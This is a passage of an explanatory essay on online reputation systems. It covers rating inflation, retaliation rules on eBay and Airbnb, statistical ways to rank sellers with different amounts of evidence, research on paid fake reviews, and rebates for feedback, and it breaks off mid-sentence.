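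In this version, a bad rating does less relative harm as inflation spreads, the reverse of the ratchet. Scores still rise if employers start out honest, because those with a high c soon prefer to inflate their ratings. The rise is fast at first and levels off once the remaining honest employers prefer to stay honest, much like the real curve. The outcome also depends on how personal the transaction is. A diner who criticises a restaurant chain on the review site Yelp feels little of the chain's loss, so the model predicts more honest ratings there than on Uber.

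An extension in the appendix adds disasters, which only weak freelancers cause and which employers always report. This restores part of the ratchet, because disasters make up a larger share of bad ratings as employers hide more of the ordinary failures. Suppose weak freelancers cause a disaster in 10% of their jobs, with the other values as before. The probability that a badly rated freelancer is strong is 20% when every employer reports ordinary failures, about 11% when only one in ten does, and zero when none do.

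Even then, the penalty shrinks at first because good ratings are losing information too. With these numbers, it starts to grow only once about three in four employers hide ordinary failures. The ratchet is a plausible explanation when the scale is already crowded near the top and a single four stands out. It is less convincing for the early years, when ratings rose fastest.

### Publishing the private scores

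The site created a test of these ideas in March 2015, when it announced that it would use employers' private scores to calculate a public average for each freelancer. It updated the average only after every five new scores, so that freelancers could not work out who had given which. A freelancer could now lose work because of a bad private score, but the employer who gave it faced little risk of personal revenge. If employers had feared only revenge, their private scores should have stayed much the same.

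Scores began to rise immediately. Employers now had more information when hiring, so better matching could have caused the rise. To check this, Filippas and colleagues again predicted each score from the written comment. The predicted scores changed little. Across almost 900,000 jobs, the gap between actual and predicted scores grew by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. A stricter analysis, which compared each employer's scores before and after the announcement, showed an immediate jump of about 0.07 points and a further increase of 0.011 points a month.

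These are small movements on a scale where the average was already above 9. The steady monthly increase matters more because it can continue for years. In their 2019 draft, Filippas and colleagues calculated that at that pace the average would reach the maximum about seven years after the change. The calculation assumes a constant increase well beyond the period covered by the data, but their own model implies that the increase should slow.

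The test results favour sympathy as the motive. The platform's surveys give this some support, since some employers said they did not want to harm the freelancer, though others said they feared retaliation. Neither source rules out pressure from freelancers. Once the score mattered, freelancers had a reason to ask for a ten, and employers may have agreed to avoid an awkward conversation. Whatever the motive, employers rated more candidly when the scores had no consequences for the freelancer. Filippas and colleagues see a basic conflict between giving ratings consequences and keeping them informative.

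### Attempts to make honesty safer

eBay attacked retaliation directly. In May 2007 it added the detailed star ratings, which sellers could see only as averages. Retaliation continued, because the main rating still carried the buyer's name. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings at all. Buyers could then complain without risk to their own record, so one would expect more complaints.

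Hui and colleagues compared electronics sales before and after sellers were banned from retaliating against buyers with negative ratings. Negative ratings of sellers fell by 50%, low star ratings by 19% and disputes by 17%. Fear of a bad rating had never affected whether buyers opened disputes, so the drop in disputes suggests that service improved. The researchers attribute between 49% and 77% of the improvement to weak sellers selling less or leaving, and the rest to better service by those who stayed. Sellers who had relied on retaliation to protect their scores lost much of their trade.

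Klein, Lambertz and Stahl studied the same change and found no rise in the number of sellers leaving, so they attributed the improvement entirely to better service. Hui and colleagues reply that the sample was made up of established sellers, who rarely quit, and that a seller can sell less without leaving. Neither study had a comparison group that kept the old rules. eBay also began to count neutral ratings against sellers in May 2008, which gave them a separate reason to take more care. When Hui and colleagues allowed for existing trends and followed individual sellers, low star ratings fell by only 3.2%. The evidence supports the direction of the change well but leaves its size uncertain.

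Scores can also rise because service improves, not only because of inflation. Sellers' scores improved after the May 2008 ban partly because buyers were getting better service, even though the ban had made criticism easier.

A less drastic remedy keeps ratings on both sides but hides them until both parties have rated or the deadline has passed. Neither party can then use its rating to punish or reward the other's. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels tried both remedies in a laboratory market modelled on eBay. According to Sterner, ratings were more informative under either remedy than under the original rule. Hiding ratings also led participants to rate less often and less generously, and the two parties' ratings matched less closely, though they did not become independent.

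*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) reports a test of simultaneous disclosure on customers of Airbnb, a site for short-term home rentals. Before 2014, Airbnb published each review immediately. In the experiment, randomly chosen guests and hosts saw each other's reviews only after both had submitted them, or after two weeks. The share of guests whose review contained negative text rose by 12%, and the share of hosts by 17%. One-star ratings from guests fell by 31%, which Holtz and Fradkin attribute to less retaliation. Contrary to the laboratory result, people also reviewed more often, apparently because they were curious to read what the other side had written.

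The average rating from guests fell by only 0.25%, enough to turn a 4.80 into a 4.79, and the researchers did not find that customers made better choices. A later article by Fradkin, *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, reports no detectable effect on market outcomes despite very large samples.

Sterner concludes that current designs have largely solved retaliation, and cites the scarcity of recent studies as a sign of success. That is weak evidence, since retaliation is also harder to study once sellers can no longer rate buyers freely. More importantly, preventing retaliation does not stop ratings from inflating. Scores rose in all five marketplaces, even though the labour market had used simultaneous disclosure from the start and the other four also prevented tit-for-tat ratings.

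### Words in place of stars

Another approach is to replace stars with descriptions. Five stars has no fixed meaning, so raters follow custom, which changes over time. A description such as "better than most freelancers I have hired" is harder to apply to everyone, and an employer can choose a lower option without insulting anybody if that option is still a compliment.

Garg and Johari tested this idea in a randomised trial on an online labour market. The trial added a question to the feedback form and varied its wording. Some employers chose from verbal scales weighted toward praise, with several grades of good work. The verbal answers were considerably less inflated than numerical ones and distinguished better between stronger and weaker freelancers.

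The trial supports the view that crowding comes partly from the scale, not only from the raters. It doesn't show whether the words would keep their meaning. Freelancers could learn which phrase wins them work and ask for it, just as they ask for five stars. Filippas and colleagues expect that adding rating dimensions or raising the maximum score would help only for a while. The sentence comparison gives some reason for caution about words, since "would hire again" also came with more stars in 2015 than in 2008.

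A quota on top ratings would prevent upward drift. The US Army, for example, allows senior officers to give a "most qualified" rating to at most half of the officers they assess. Such a rule can work for a manager who ranks many people together, but a marketplace cannot easily apply it to a customer who hires one freelancer a year.

### What 4.7 means when the average moves

On the labour market, a score of 4.7 was almost a full star above the average in early 2007 and 0.15 below it in May 2016. Between January 2014 and May 2016, 82.8% of individual ratings were above 4.75, so a 4.7 was in the lowest fifth. A newcomer who assumes that 4.7 out of 5 is excellent will misread it. Holtz and Fradkin suggest that platforms could instead show how a user's score compares with other users' scores.

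Relative scores would fully correct for inflation if it raised every rating by the same amount, but ratings cannot go above five. Once jobs that would have earned 4.4 and 4.9 both get 5.0, no later adjustment can separate them.

To estimate how much information ratings had lost, Filippas and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each quarter's ratings came from differences between freelancers. The share that these differences could not explain rose from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016. Their calculation assumes that the spread of freelancers' abilities stayed the same. If weak freelancers left the site, as weak sellers left eBay, the remaining ones would be more alike and the unexplained share would rise even without inflation. Clients would still learn less from the ratings about which freelancers were better.

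Inflation also distorts comparisons between people who joined at different times. Suppose a freelancer did ten jobs in early 2007 and ten of equal value in May 2016, and each job received the average rating for its period. The freelancer's lifetime score would be about 4.30, while a newcomer with ten average ratings from May 2016 would have 4.85. The 0.55-point gap comes entirely from the older ratings, and if the estimates from written comments are right, more than half of it exists because raters were stricter in 2007. The site largely avoids this problem by giving more prominence to the score for the last six months.

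## What an average leaves out

Even if every buyer left an honest rating, so that silence and leniency no longer raised the score, the percentage of positive ratings would measure only the share of past sales that went well. It leaves out how many sales there were, what each was worth, when the failures happened and what went wrong, all of which a buyer needs to know before the next purchase.

### How much a flawless record proves

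A seller with 3 good sales out of 3 and a seller with 1,000 out of 1,000 both score 100%. To compare them, suppose that a seller fails on each order with probability p, whatever happened on the others. The chance of n good orders in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a flawless record 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

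p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For a seller with no failed sales, the rule of three estimates the 95% upper bound on the failure rate as 3 divided by the number of sales. The bound is about 3% after 100 flawless sales and about 0.3% after 1,000. The approximation is poor for very short records. After three flawless sales it gives 100%, while the exact equation gives 63%.

The rule became known in medicine through a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. They advise using it when there are more than 30 cases.

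A seller with a failure rate of 3% has about a 35% chance of four or more failures in the next 100 orders. An upper bound of 3% on the failure rate therefore does not guarantee at most three failures in those orders. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, reject this kind of extension to future cases.

### A best guess instead of a bound

The rule of three tells a buyer how bad a seller with a perfect record might be. For a best guess, statisticians often use a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior, an assumption about how likely each level of reliability was before the first sale. If every level from 0 to 100% was equally likely, then after s good sales out of n the probability that the next one goes well is

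(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The result is the same as if every seller had started with one good sale and one bad one. A seller with 3 good sales out of 3 gets 80%, one with 100 out of 100 gets 99.0%, and one with 990 out of 1,000 gets 98.9%. The first two sellers both display a perfect score, but their results differ by 19 points, while the last two differ by only about 0.1 points.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002) based a reputation system on this estimate in *The Beta Reputation System*. The system represents each trader by a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each level of reliability is, given the ratings so far. The curve depends on the number of good ratings plus one and the number of bad ratings plus one. With seven good ratings and one bad, these are 8 and 2, so the curve's average is 8 ÷ (8 + 2), or 0.8. More ratings make the curve narrower. A half-satisfied buyer can split a rating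 between good and bad, and the system can give less weight to raters with poor reputations.

The estimate for a short record depends heavily on the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that treating all failure rates as equally likely puts half the probability on rates above 50%, which is often absurd and would be on eBay, where the mean percent positive was 99.3%. Suppose a site instead treats every newcomer as having 100 earlier sales, 99.3 of them good. The newcomer with 3 out of 3 then gets 99.3% and ranks above the seller with 990 out of 1,000, who gets 99.0%. This prior may overrate newcomers, because the average for existing sellers omits many who did badly and left.

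Winkler and colleagues illustrate the problem with a new contrast agent for medical scans. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. When the researchers started from a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the 95% bound was 0.11%. A record without failures rules out high rates but barely distinguishes between low ones, so that distinction has to come mostly from the prior.

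They also warn against using the upper bound as a best guess in further calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while the researchers' best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%. The seemingly cautious bound therefore made the disorder look less likely. Likewise, a buyer working out the average loss on an order should use the best estimate, and keep the bound for judging how bad things might be.

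### Ranking sellers with different amounts of evidence

If a site sorts by plain average, an item with 2 positive ratings out of 2 ranks above one with 100 out of 101. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, uses this example to argue for sorting by the lower end of a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true share of good outcomes.

The textbook 95% interval runs from p̂ − m to p̂ + m, where p̂ is the observed share and the margin m is

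m = 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

For a perfect record p̂ is 1, so the margin is zero whether the seller has made 3 sales or 3,000. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise the same formula in small tests of language models. The formula can also be unreliable for long records. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the interval contains the true value when the true failure rate is 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% with 592, because the extra trial moves the upper end of the interval for a record with exactly one failure just below 0.5%.

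The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, calculates the margin from each candidate value p instead of from the observed share. It contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a perfect record, its lower end simplifies to n ÷ (n + 3.84), which rises towards 100% as sales accumulate.

| Good sales | Percent positive | Bayesian estimate, equal prior | Lower end of 95% Wilson interval |
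|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 80.0% | 43.9% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 99.0% | 96.3% |
| 990 of 1,000 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

The Bayesian estimate ranks a seller with 100 positive ratings out of 100 very slightly ahead of one with 990 out of 1,000. The Wilson ranking reverses that order because the shorter record leaves a greater risk that the seller is less reliable than the score suggests. Which order is better depends on how much a buyer minds that risk.

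Reddit, a discussion site, adopted the Wilson method for sorting comments. Stack Overflow's *alternate sorting orders* (2009) quotes the cartoonist Randall Munroe explaining that a comment with 10 votes for and 1 against may rank above one with 40 for and 20 against. The lower ends of their 95% intervals are 62% and 54%, respectively. Munroe added that a comment ranked too high will soon get the votes that correct its position.

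A comment placed too low may never get enough votes to rise. The developers of Lemmy, another discussion platform, complain that under this method early comments collect the votes while newer ones stay unseen at the bottom. On a marketplace, a newcomer would need more than 200 flawless sales to overtake the seller with 990 out of 1,000, and would have to find those buyers from a low position in the list. In *Bayesian Average Ratings* (2012), Miller proposed a Bayesian method as a more flexible alternative. A site can use the prior to decide how favorably to rank newcomers.

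### Two sellers at 99%

Two sellers with identical rating counts can pose very different risks. Suppose each has 990 good ratings out of 1,000. The first sells everything at $20 and fails to deliver 1% of orders, so buyers lose 1% of what they pay. The second delivers 990 orders of $10 but takes payment for 10 orders of $1,000 without delivering them. Its buyers lose $10,000 of the $19,900 they pay, or 50.3%.

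Both sellers have a percent positive of 99.0%, a Bayesian estimate of 98.9% and the same Wilson interval. The second seller may have planned to cheat on the large orders, or may be unable to obtain expensive goods. Either way, a buyer about to spend $1,000 needs to know about the pattern.

A site can give larger orders more weight, an option Jøsang and Ismail include. With ratings weighted by price, the first seller still scores 99.0%, but the second drops to 49.7%.

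If a weighted score counts every dollar as one observation, a newcomer who delivers a single $1,000 order gets a Bayesian estimate of 99.9%, the same as a seller with a thousand separate successes. Dividing each price by the seller's average price avoids this, but a few large orders can still dominate the score. A standard measure of the information in a weighted average is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the second seller this is about 39, so the weighted score is roughly as precise as one from 39 equal orders.

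The 49.7% figure is also misleading for any particular purchase from the second seller, whose cheap orders always arrive and whose expensive ones never do. Separate scores by price would be clearer. Below $100, all 990 of the seller's sales were good, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. Above $100, all 10 sales failed, so the 95% lower bound on the failure rate is about 74%.

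For a seller who has never handled an expensive order, like the one who went from $8 phone cases to a $2,000 camera, the Bayesian formula gives (0 + 1) ÷ (0 + 2), or 50%, in the upper price range. Cheap sales don't count in that range, so this is just the prior, the estimate before any sales are considered.

### Recent failures in a long record

A lifetime average responds slowly when a seller gets worse. Suppose a seller succeeds on 99.5% of the first 4,800 orders, then switches to a cheaper supplier and succeeds on only 90% of the next 200. The failure rate rises twentyfold, but the lifetime average falls only from 99.5% to 99.1%. An average of the last 1,000 orders would be 97.6%, and an average of the last 200 would be 90%.

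Shorter windows are less precise. A seller who steadily gets 99% of orders right will typically have 990 successes over 1,000 orders, with a Wilson interval from 98.2% to 99.5%. Over 100 orders, the typical record is 99 successes, and the interval is about four times as wide, from 94.6% to 99.8%. By chance alone, this seller's score over 100 orders will be 97% or lower about 8% of the time, so a buyer who took every such dip for a decline would often abandon a good seller.

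Whether the window is measured in time or in orders also matters. eBay's 12-month window may contain thousands of ratings for a large shop and only a handful for an occasional seller. A window of 100 orders would give both scores the same precision, but the occasional seller's might reach back ten years.

A window also affects how sellers behave. In *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, Aperjis and Johari (2010) study how sellers with scores of this type choose between earning more now by being dishonest and earning more later through a better reputation. The length of the window determines how the effect of a failure is spread over later sales. In a window of 10 orders, one failure lowers the score by 10 percentage points for the next 10 sales. In a window of 1,000, it lowers the score by 0.1 points for the next 1,000.

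The short-window and long-window penalties add up to the same total, but the long-window penalty comes so late that an impatient seller hardly feels it. If prices move in proportion to the score and the seller values each sale 1% less than the one before, the short-window penalty matters nearly ten times as much to the seller. But a short window also punishes honest sellers heavily for bad luck, and buyers who know how noisy the score is may give it less weight.

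A site can gradually reduce the weight of old ratings instead of cutting them off at a fixed point. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the weight of every existing rating by a forgetting factor each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a rating has about a third of its original weight after ten more ratings. Suppose 25 good ratings are followed by 25 bad ones. The estimated chance that the next rating will be good is 50% without forgetting and 14% with a factor of 0.9, which is much closer to what the next buyer should expect.

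The forgetting factor limits how much evidence a seller can accumulate. At 0.9, the weights never total more than 10, so even a seller who never fails cannot score above (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 91.7%. A factor of 0.99 raises the maximum score to 99.0% but makes the score slower to react. In *Optimal Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, Dai, Jin and colleagues (2018) use a statistical model to combine restaurant reviews, allowing for changes in quality and for differences in reviewers' strictness and accuracy.

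### Late parcels and fraud

In a percentage score, a parcel that arrives two days late and a box that contains a brick instead of the product each count as one failure. If one seller sends 10 late parcels in 1,000 orders and another sends 10 bricks in 1,000 orders, both score 99.0%. Suppose a late parcel costs the buyer $2 in inconvenience and a brick costs the full $50 price. The average loss per order is then 2 cents with the first seller and 50 cents with the second.

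The buyer also needs different precautions for different kinds of failure. Ordering a week early helps with slow delivery, and a payment method that allows refunds helps against fraud, but neither helps with the other problem. To choose between them, the buyer has to know how many failures of each kind there were.

Counts for each type of failure are less certain than the total because each contains fewer cases. If 8 of a seller's 10 failures were late parcels and 2 were counterfeits, the observed counterfeit rate is 0.2%, but the Wilson interval runs from 0.05% to 0.7%. Buyers may also ignore the breakdown, as nearly all of them did with eBay's separate stars for description and postage. A site could avoid this by showing the most serious category beside the main score.

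### Why recalculation cannot restore the details

The Bayesian and Wilson formulas can distinguish 3 successful sales out of 3 from 1,000 out of 1,000 only because they use the number of sales as well as the score. If a seller has had 1,000 orders and scores exactly 99.0%, a buyer can work out that 10 orders failed, but not which 10. About 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of 10 orders would give the same percentage.

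To distinguish sellers with similar scores, a site would have to publish details that the average leaves out. The number of rated sales shows how precise the score is, and eBay's running total already gives a rough idea of that number. The dates of ratings can show a recent decline, order values can show that a seller fails mainly on expensive goods, and complaint categories can separate delays from fraud.

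The data must also link each order's outcome to its value, date and category, because separate lists of prices and failures would not show whether the expensive orders were the ones that failed. But grouping sales by several of these details at once soon leaves very few in each group. If a site divides 1,000 flawless sales evenly across four price ranges and four quarters of the year, each of the 16 groups contains about 62 sales, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% for all the sales together to nearly 5% for each group.

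### What the formulas assume

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, lists three conditions for the rule of three: the events must be independent, each must have only two possible outcomes, and the probability must stay constant. The basic Bayesian and Wilson formulas need the same conditions. If all three held, averaging would do little harm, because the numbers of sales and failures would contain everything a buyer could learn from the record about the failure rate. Real sellers break these conditions, so dates and prices matter too.

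Orders are not independent when one cause affects many of them. Suppose that a seller's 1,000 phone cases came in 10 batches and that each batch is either entirely sound or entirely faulty. A flawless record then amounts to only 10 independent trials, and the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 0.3%. The dependence is weaker in most situations. If two orders from the same batch have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 sales provide about as much information as 92 independent ones.

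Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped results like these, using test questions based on the same text. With small samples, the textbook confidence interval missed the true value too often, even after the standard correction for grouping. A Bayesian model can estimate how much the groups differ, but only if the data show which results belong together, and a seller's percentage does not show which ratings came from the same batch.

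The probability of a bad sale stays constant only if the seller's conduct does. After 1,000 independent flawless sales, the 0.3% bound applies to the business as the seller ran it during those sales. More sales under the same conditions would lower the bound further, but they would not show how the seller would behave with a new supplier, at ten times the price, or after deciding to close the account.

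## Fake, paid-for and price-driven ratings

In the calculations so far, every rating came from a customer who paid the listed price and received nothing for the rating. But some sellers buy five-star reviews, some pay customers for feedback of any kind, and some sell below cost until they have enough good ratings to raise their prices. Buying five-star reviews is fraud, while discounts are legal and usually welcome, but both can raise a score without the goods getting any better.

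### Buying reviews through Facebook

In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) describe how sellers on Amazon recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. They found about 23 such groups on a typical day between March and October 2020. The average group had 16,000 members and received 568 requests for reviews a day. Many people belonged to several groups, so adding these figures up would overstate the market's size.

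To buy a review on Amazon, a seller posts a photograph of the product and some search words. The reviewer uses them to find the product, because a direct link might alert Amazon's fraud detection, and buys it at full price. About ten days later the reviewer posts a five-star review, preferably with a long text and pictures, and the seller refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers added a payment, averaging $6.24. Because the reviewer did buy the item, Amazon labels the review a verified purchase.

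The main cost to the seller is the product itself. Take an item with a price of $25 that costs $15 to make. Using the researchers' figures for sales tax (6.56%), PayPal's fee (2.9%) and Amazon's commission (8%), one fake review costs the seller $15 plus 17.46% of $25, or $19.37. A genuine sale brings in $23 after commission, a profit of $8. The review therefore pays for itself if it leads to

19.37 ÷ 8 ≈ 2.4 extra sales

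If the item costs $20 to make, a fake review costs the seller $24.37 and each sale earns $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales to recover the cost of the review. At the same price, fake reviews are a better investment for sellers whose products cost less to make. The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment.

The research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. Most were neither new nor badly rated. Only 94 were in their first month on Amazon. The 1,500 products averaged 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, although earlier fake reviews may have raised that average. Sales had typically been falling for some weeks before the first Facebook post recruiting reviewers. Once recruitment began, new reviews per week nearly doubled and estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week.

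Many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so the reviews did not necessarily cause the rise in sales. To isolate the reviews' effect, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. They compared 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting reviewers around then, and gained almost no lasting reviews from it, with 1,307 products whose sellers had started at other times. Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 as the best seller. After recruitment began, the rank number rose by about 22% for the 74 products and fell by about 16% for the others. Fake reviews therefore lowered the rank number by about 31% relative to the 74 products.

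The unlucky group is small, and its products were older and had more reviews, so the researchers matched similar products. The pandemic also abruptly changed what people bought in mid-March 2020. The analysis accounts for changes that affected all products in a given week, but not for changes that affected only some. The effect disappeared when the researchers moved the deletion date four weeks earlier or later in their analysis, which supports the finding.

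He and colleagues found that after sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, sales fell and average ratings dropped below their level before the campaign. Some economic theories predict the opposite, that good sellers gain most from fake reviews because satisfied customers will keep buying, which would make a fake review resemble an advertisement for a good product. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after recruitment stopped. Some of those customers may have rated harshly to correct a score they considered inflated, but that too suggests that the product was worse than they had expected.

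### Who has most to gain

On sites where anyone can post a review, researchers rarely see fake reviewers being recruited, so they have to infer fraud from patterns. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared reviews of the same hotels on two travel sites. TripAdvisor let anyone review a hotel, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night there through the site in the previous six months.

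The researchers expected independent hotels with small owners to cheat most, because the owner of a single hotel keeps all the profit and risks only that hotel, while a scandal at one hotel in a chain can damage the others. To test this, they compared hotels' shares of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor and Expedia. The TripAdvisor share, relative to the Expedia share, was higher for independent hotels than for chain hotels. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 37 of them with five stars, and the researchers estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. This estimate does not show how many fake reviews the chain hotels had.

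TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would produce the same result without fraud, but the reviews of neighbouring hotels are harder to explain that way. A hotel next to an independent one with a small owner had an estimated six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel, out of an average of 30 reviews with one or two stars. Travellers have little reason to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door, but the neighbouring hotel's owner has a reason to post fake negative reviews of a competitor.

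Luca and Zervas, in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, where software filters out about 16% of them as suspicious. Restaurants with few reviews, or with recent bad ones, were more likely to have favourable suspicious reviews, and restaurants facing more competition received hostile ones more often. Because the filter makes mistakes, 16% is not a measured rate of fraud, but results for businesses that Yelp caught trying to buy reviews in a sting operation support the main findings.

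Fake bad reviews of competitors' products are less likely on Amazon. As He and colleagues point out, a seller who wants a verified one has to pay the competitor's full price for the product.

### What fake reviews cost buyers

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) measured the harm from fake reviews by having 10,000 British participants shop on an imitation of Amazon. Each chose one of five equally priced products, such as headphones, and had a chance of receiving it. The consumer group Which? had rated one of the five a "Best Buy", one a "Don't Buy" and the other three mediocre, but participants did not see these ratings.

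Inflated stars made participants 5.8 percentage points more likely to choose the worst product, a relative increase of 55%, so about 10.5% must have chosen it without them. Fake written reviews added about six more points, bringing the total to roughly 22%, slightly above the 20% expected if people had picked at random. Even sloppy fakes, including ones in which the reviewer admitted being paid, had a similar effect.

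To put a value on these mistakes, the researchers gave another 1,000 people full information about the products and asked what they would pay for them. Inflated star ratings and fake review texts together cost shoppers about 12 cents per dollar spent. That average includes the majority who would have chosen the same product anyway, so the people who were misled lost far more. Frequent online shoppers did worse than occasional ones. A warning at the top of the page, with tips on spotting fakes, reduced the loss by 44%.

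A real shopper can look at more than five products or buy nothing, so 12 cents is not an estimate for Amazon as a whole. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) combined data on products with fake reviews with shoppers' survey estimates of how common such reviews were. In its simulations, fake reviews moved sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and left buyers worse off, mostly because buyers believed them. General distrust of ratings also led to poor choices, but sellers had to compete on price because they could no longer rely on their ratings, and that competition made up for most of the harm from distrust.

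### Sybil accounts and proof of purchase

A seller can fake ratings alone by opening many accounts, posing as a different person on each, and rating the shop from all of them. Computer scientists call these Sybil accounts. On a site with open reviews, each additional account takes little more than an email address and a few minutes to create.

If a site accepts ratings only from purchasers, the seller has to use these accounts to buy from the shop, but gets back the goods and most of the money. With the tax and commission used above, a rating on a $25 item costs 14.56% of the price, or $3.64, plus any postage. A seller with 90 positive ratings out of 100 would need 900 more positives to reach 99% (990 out of 1,000), which would cost $3,276 before postage.

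A percentage score counts cheap and expensive sales equally, so the seller could use a $1 item instead and, at the same rates, get 900 ratings for about $131. eBay does not count repeat ratings from one buyer in the same calendar week. This slows the fraud but does not prevent it, since 18 accounts that each rate once a week could supply 900 ratings within a year. Fixed charges per sale or a minimum price for rated items would make the fraud more expensive.

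Proof of purchase also helps a site trace fake reviewers. Mayzlin and colleagues note that a reviewer who has paid by card is no longer anonymous to the site, which can look for accounts that share cards, addresses or devices. Reviewers in the Facebook groups avoid this kind of detection because they are real people with separate cards and ordinary shopping histories. Among the products in the study by He and colleagues, 98% of the reviews that Amazon later deleted came from verified purchases, compared with 96% of those it kept. The "verified purchase" label therefore did not help Amazon shoppers tell the two groups of reviews apart.

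### Detecting fakes from their wording

Researchers have long tried to identify fake reviews by their language. One early program was trained on hotel reviews that people were paid to write, and its results showed that genuine reviews contained more detail about room layout. Mayzlin and colleagues object that the paid writers had never visited the hotels. A hotel's own employee would know where the lift is, and anyone who learns which details the software uses to identify genuine reviews can add them.

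Language models let anyone produce such details with little effort. In *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"* (2025), Meng and colleagues asked people to distinguish real product reviews from machine-written ones. They were right 50.8% of the time, about what chance would produce, and language models given the same task did no better. Machine-written text isn't proof of fraud, because an honest customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up a clumsy paragraph.

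Patterns of behaviour are harder to disguise than wording. When Amazon deleted reviews en masse in March 2020, it selected them mainly by reviewer rather than by product. Among the products in the Facebook study, the deleted reviews were longer and had more photographs than those Amazon kept, although readers tend to take both features as signs of honesty. Amazon eventually removed about 43% of these products' reviews, but half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared. The median recruitment campaign lasted six days, so a seller could gain extra sales long before Amazon deleted the reviews.

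### Paying for honest feedback

Some sellers reward customers for leaving a rating, whether it is good or bad. In principle, this could correct the bias from silent buyers by giving disappointed customers a reason to leave feedback. Cabral and Li (2012), in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, tested this on eBay by auctioning identical USB drives from two seller accounts. Some listings promised a $1 or $2 rebate for "honest feedback". The researchers sent some drives immediately and others after two weeks.

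Every buyer of a promptly sent drive who left a rating gave a positive one. The slow deliveries produced these results:

| Rebate | Slow sales | Buyers who rated | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| $1 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| $2 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

For the same two-week delay, the percent positive rose from 58% without a rebate to 75% with a $1 rebate and 91% with a $2 rebate. Buyers seem to have returned a favour, which was large relative to the drives' average price of $3.82. The rebates did not attract higher bids. Complaints about slow delivery pushed one of the two accounts below eBay's minimum standards for sellers, so the problem appeared in eBay's other records even though many of the paid ratings did not reflect it.

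These numbers are very small. Even if rebates had no effect on what buyers said, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between no rebate and $2, in the same direction, about one time in ten. The published version of *A Dollar for Your Thoughts* reports a statistically significant fall in negative feedback after slow deliveries. *Harvesting Ratings*, a theoretical paper in the journal *Management Science*, puts the fall from a $1 rebate at 22%. The table's counts support the direction better than the 22% figure, since two buyers left negative ratings without a rebate and two did so with $1.

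Defenders of rebates for ratings reasonably argue that offering one is a sign of quality, because a seller who must pay for bad ratings as well as good ones profits only if most of them are good. In March 2012 the Chinese marketplace Taobao introduced a similar scheme. Software judged how informative each comment was, regardless of whether it was favourable, and Taobao paid the buyer from money the seller had deposited. Paying only for useful detail should discourage empty praise, but a buyer who is grateful for the money can still write a detailed comment that is too kind.

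### Discounts that earn good ratings

A seller can also get kinder ratings by charging less. Suppose a good kettle is worth $40 to buyers and a poor one $20. A new seller who charges $30 for good kettles leaves each buyer $10 ahead. A new seller who charges $30 for poor kettles leaves each buyer $10 worse off and gets complaints. If the price of the poor kettle is $10 instead, its buyers also come out $10 ahead, and they praise it as a bargain. If it costs $12 to make, selling 100 of them loses $200. The seller then raises the price to $30. New buyers see the praise but not the earlier price, and the seller earns $18 on each kettle and recovers the loss after 12 sales.

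*Harvesting Ratings* calls this practice ratings harvesting and analyses it in a model with two periods. A newcomer, who may be good or poor, competes with an established firm whose quality everyone knows. After buying at price p, a customer discovers the quality q, measured in money, and compares the gain or loss with e, the effort of leaving a rating:

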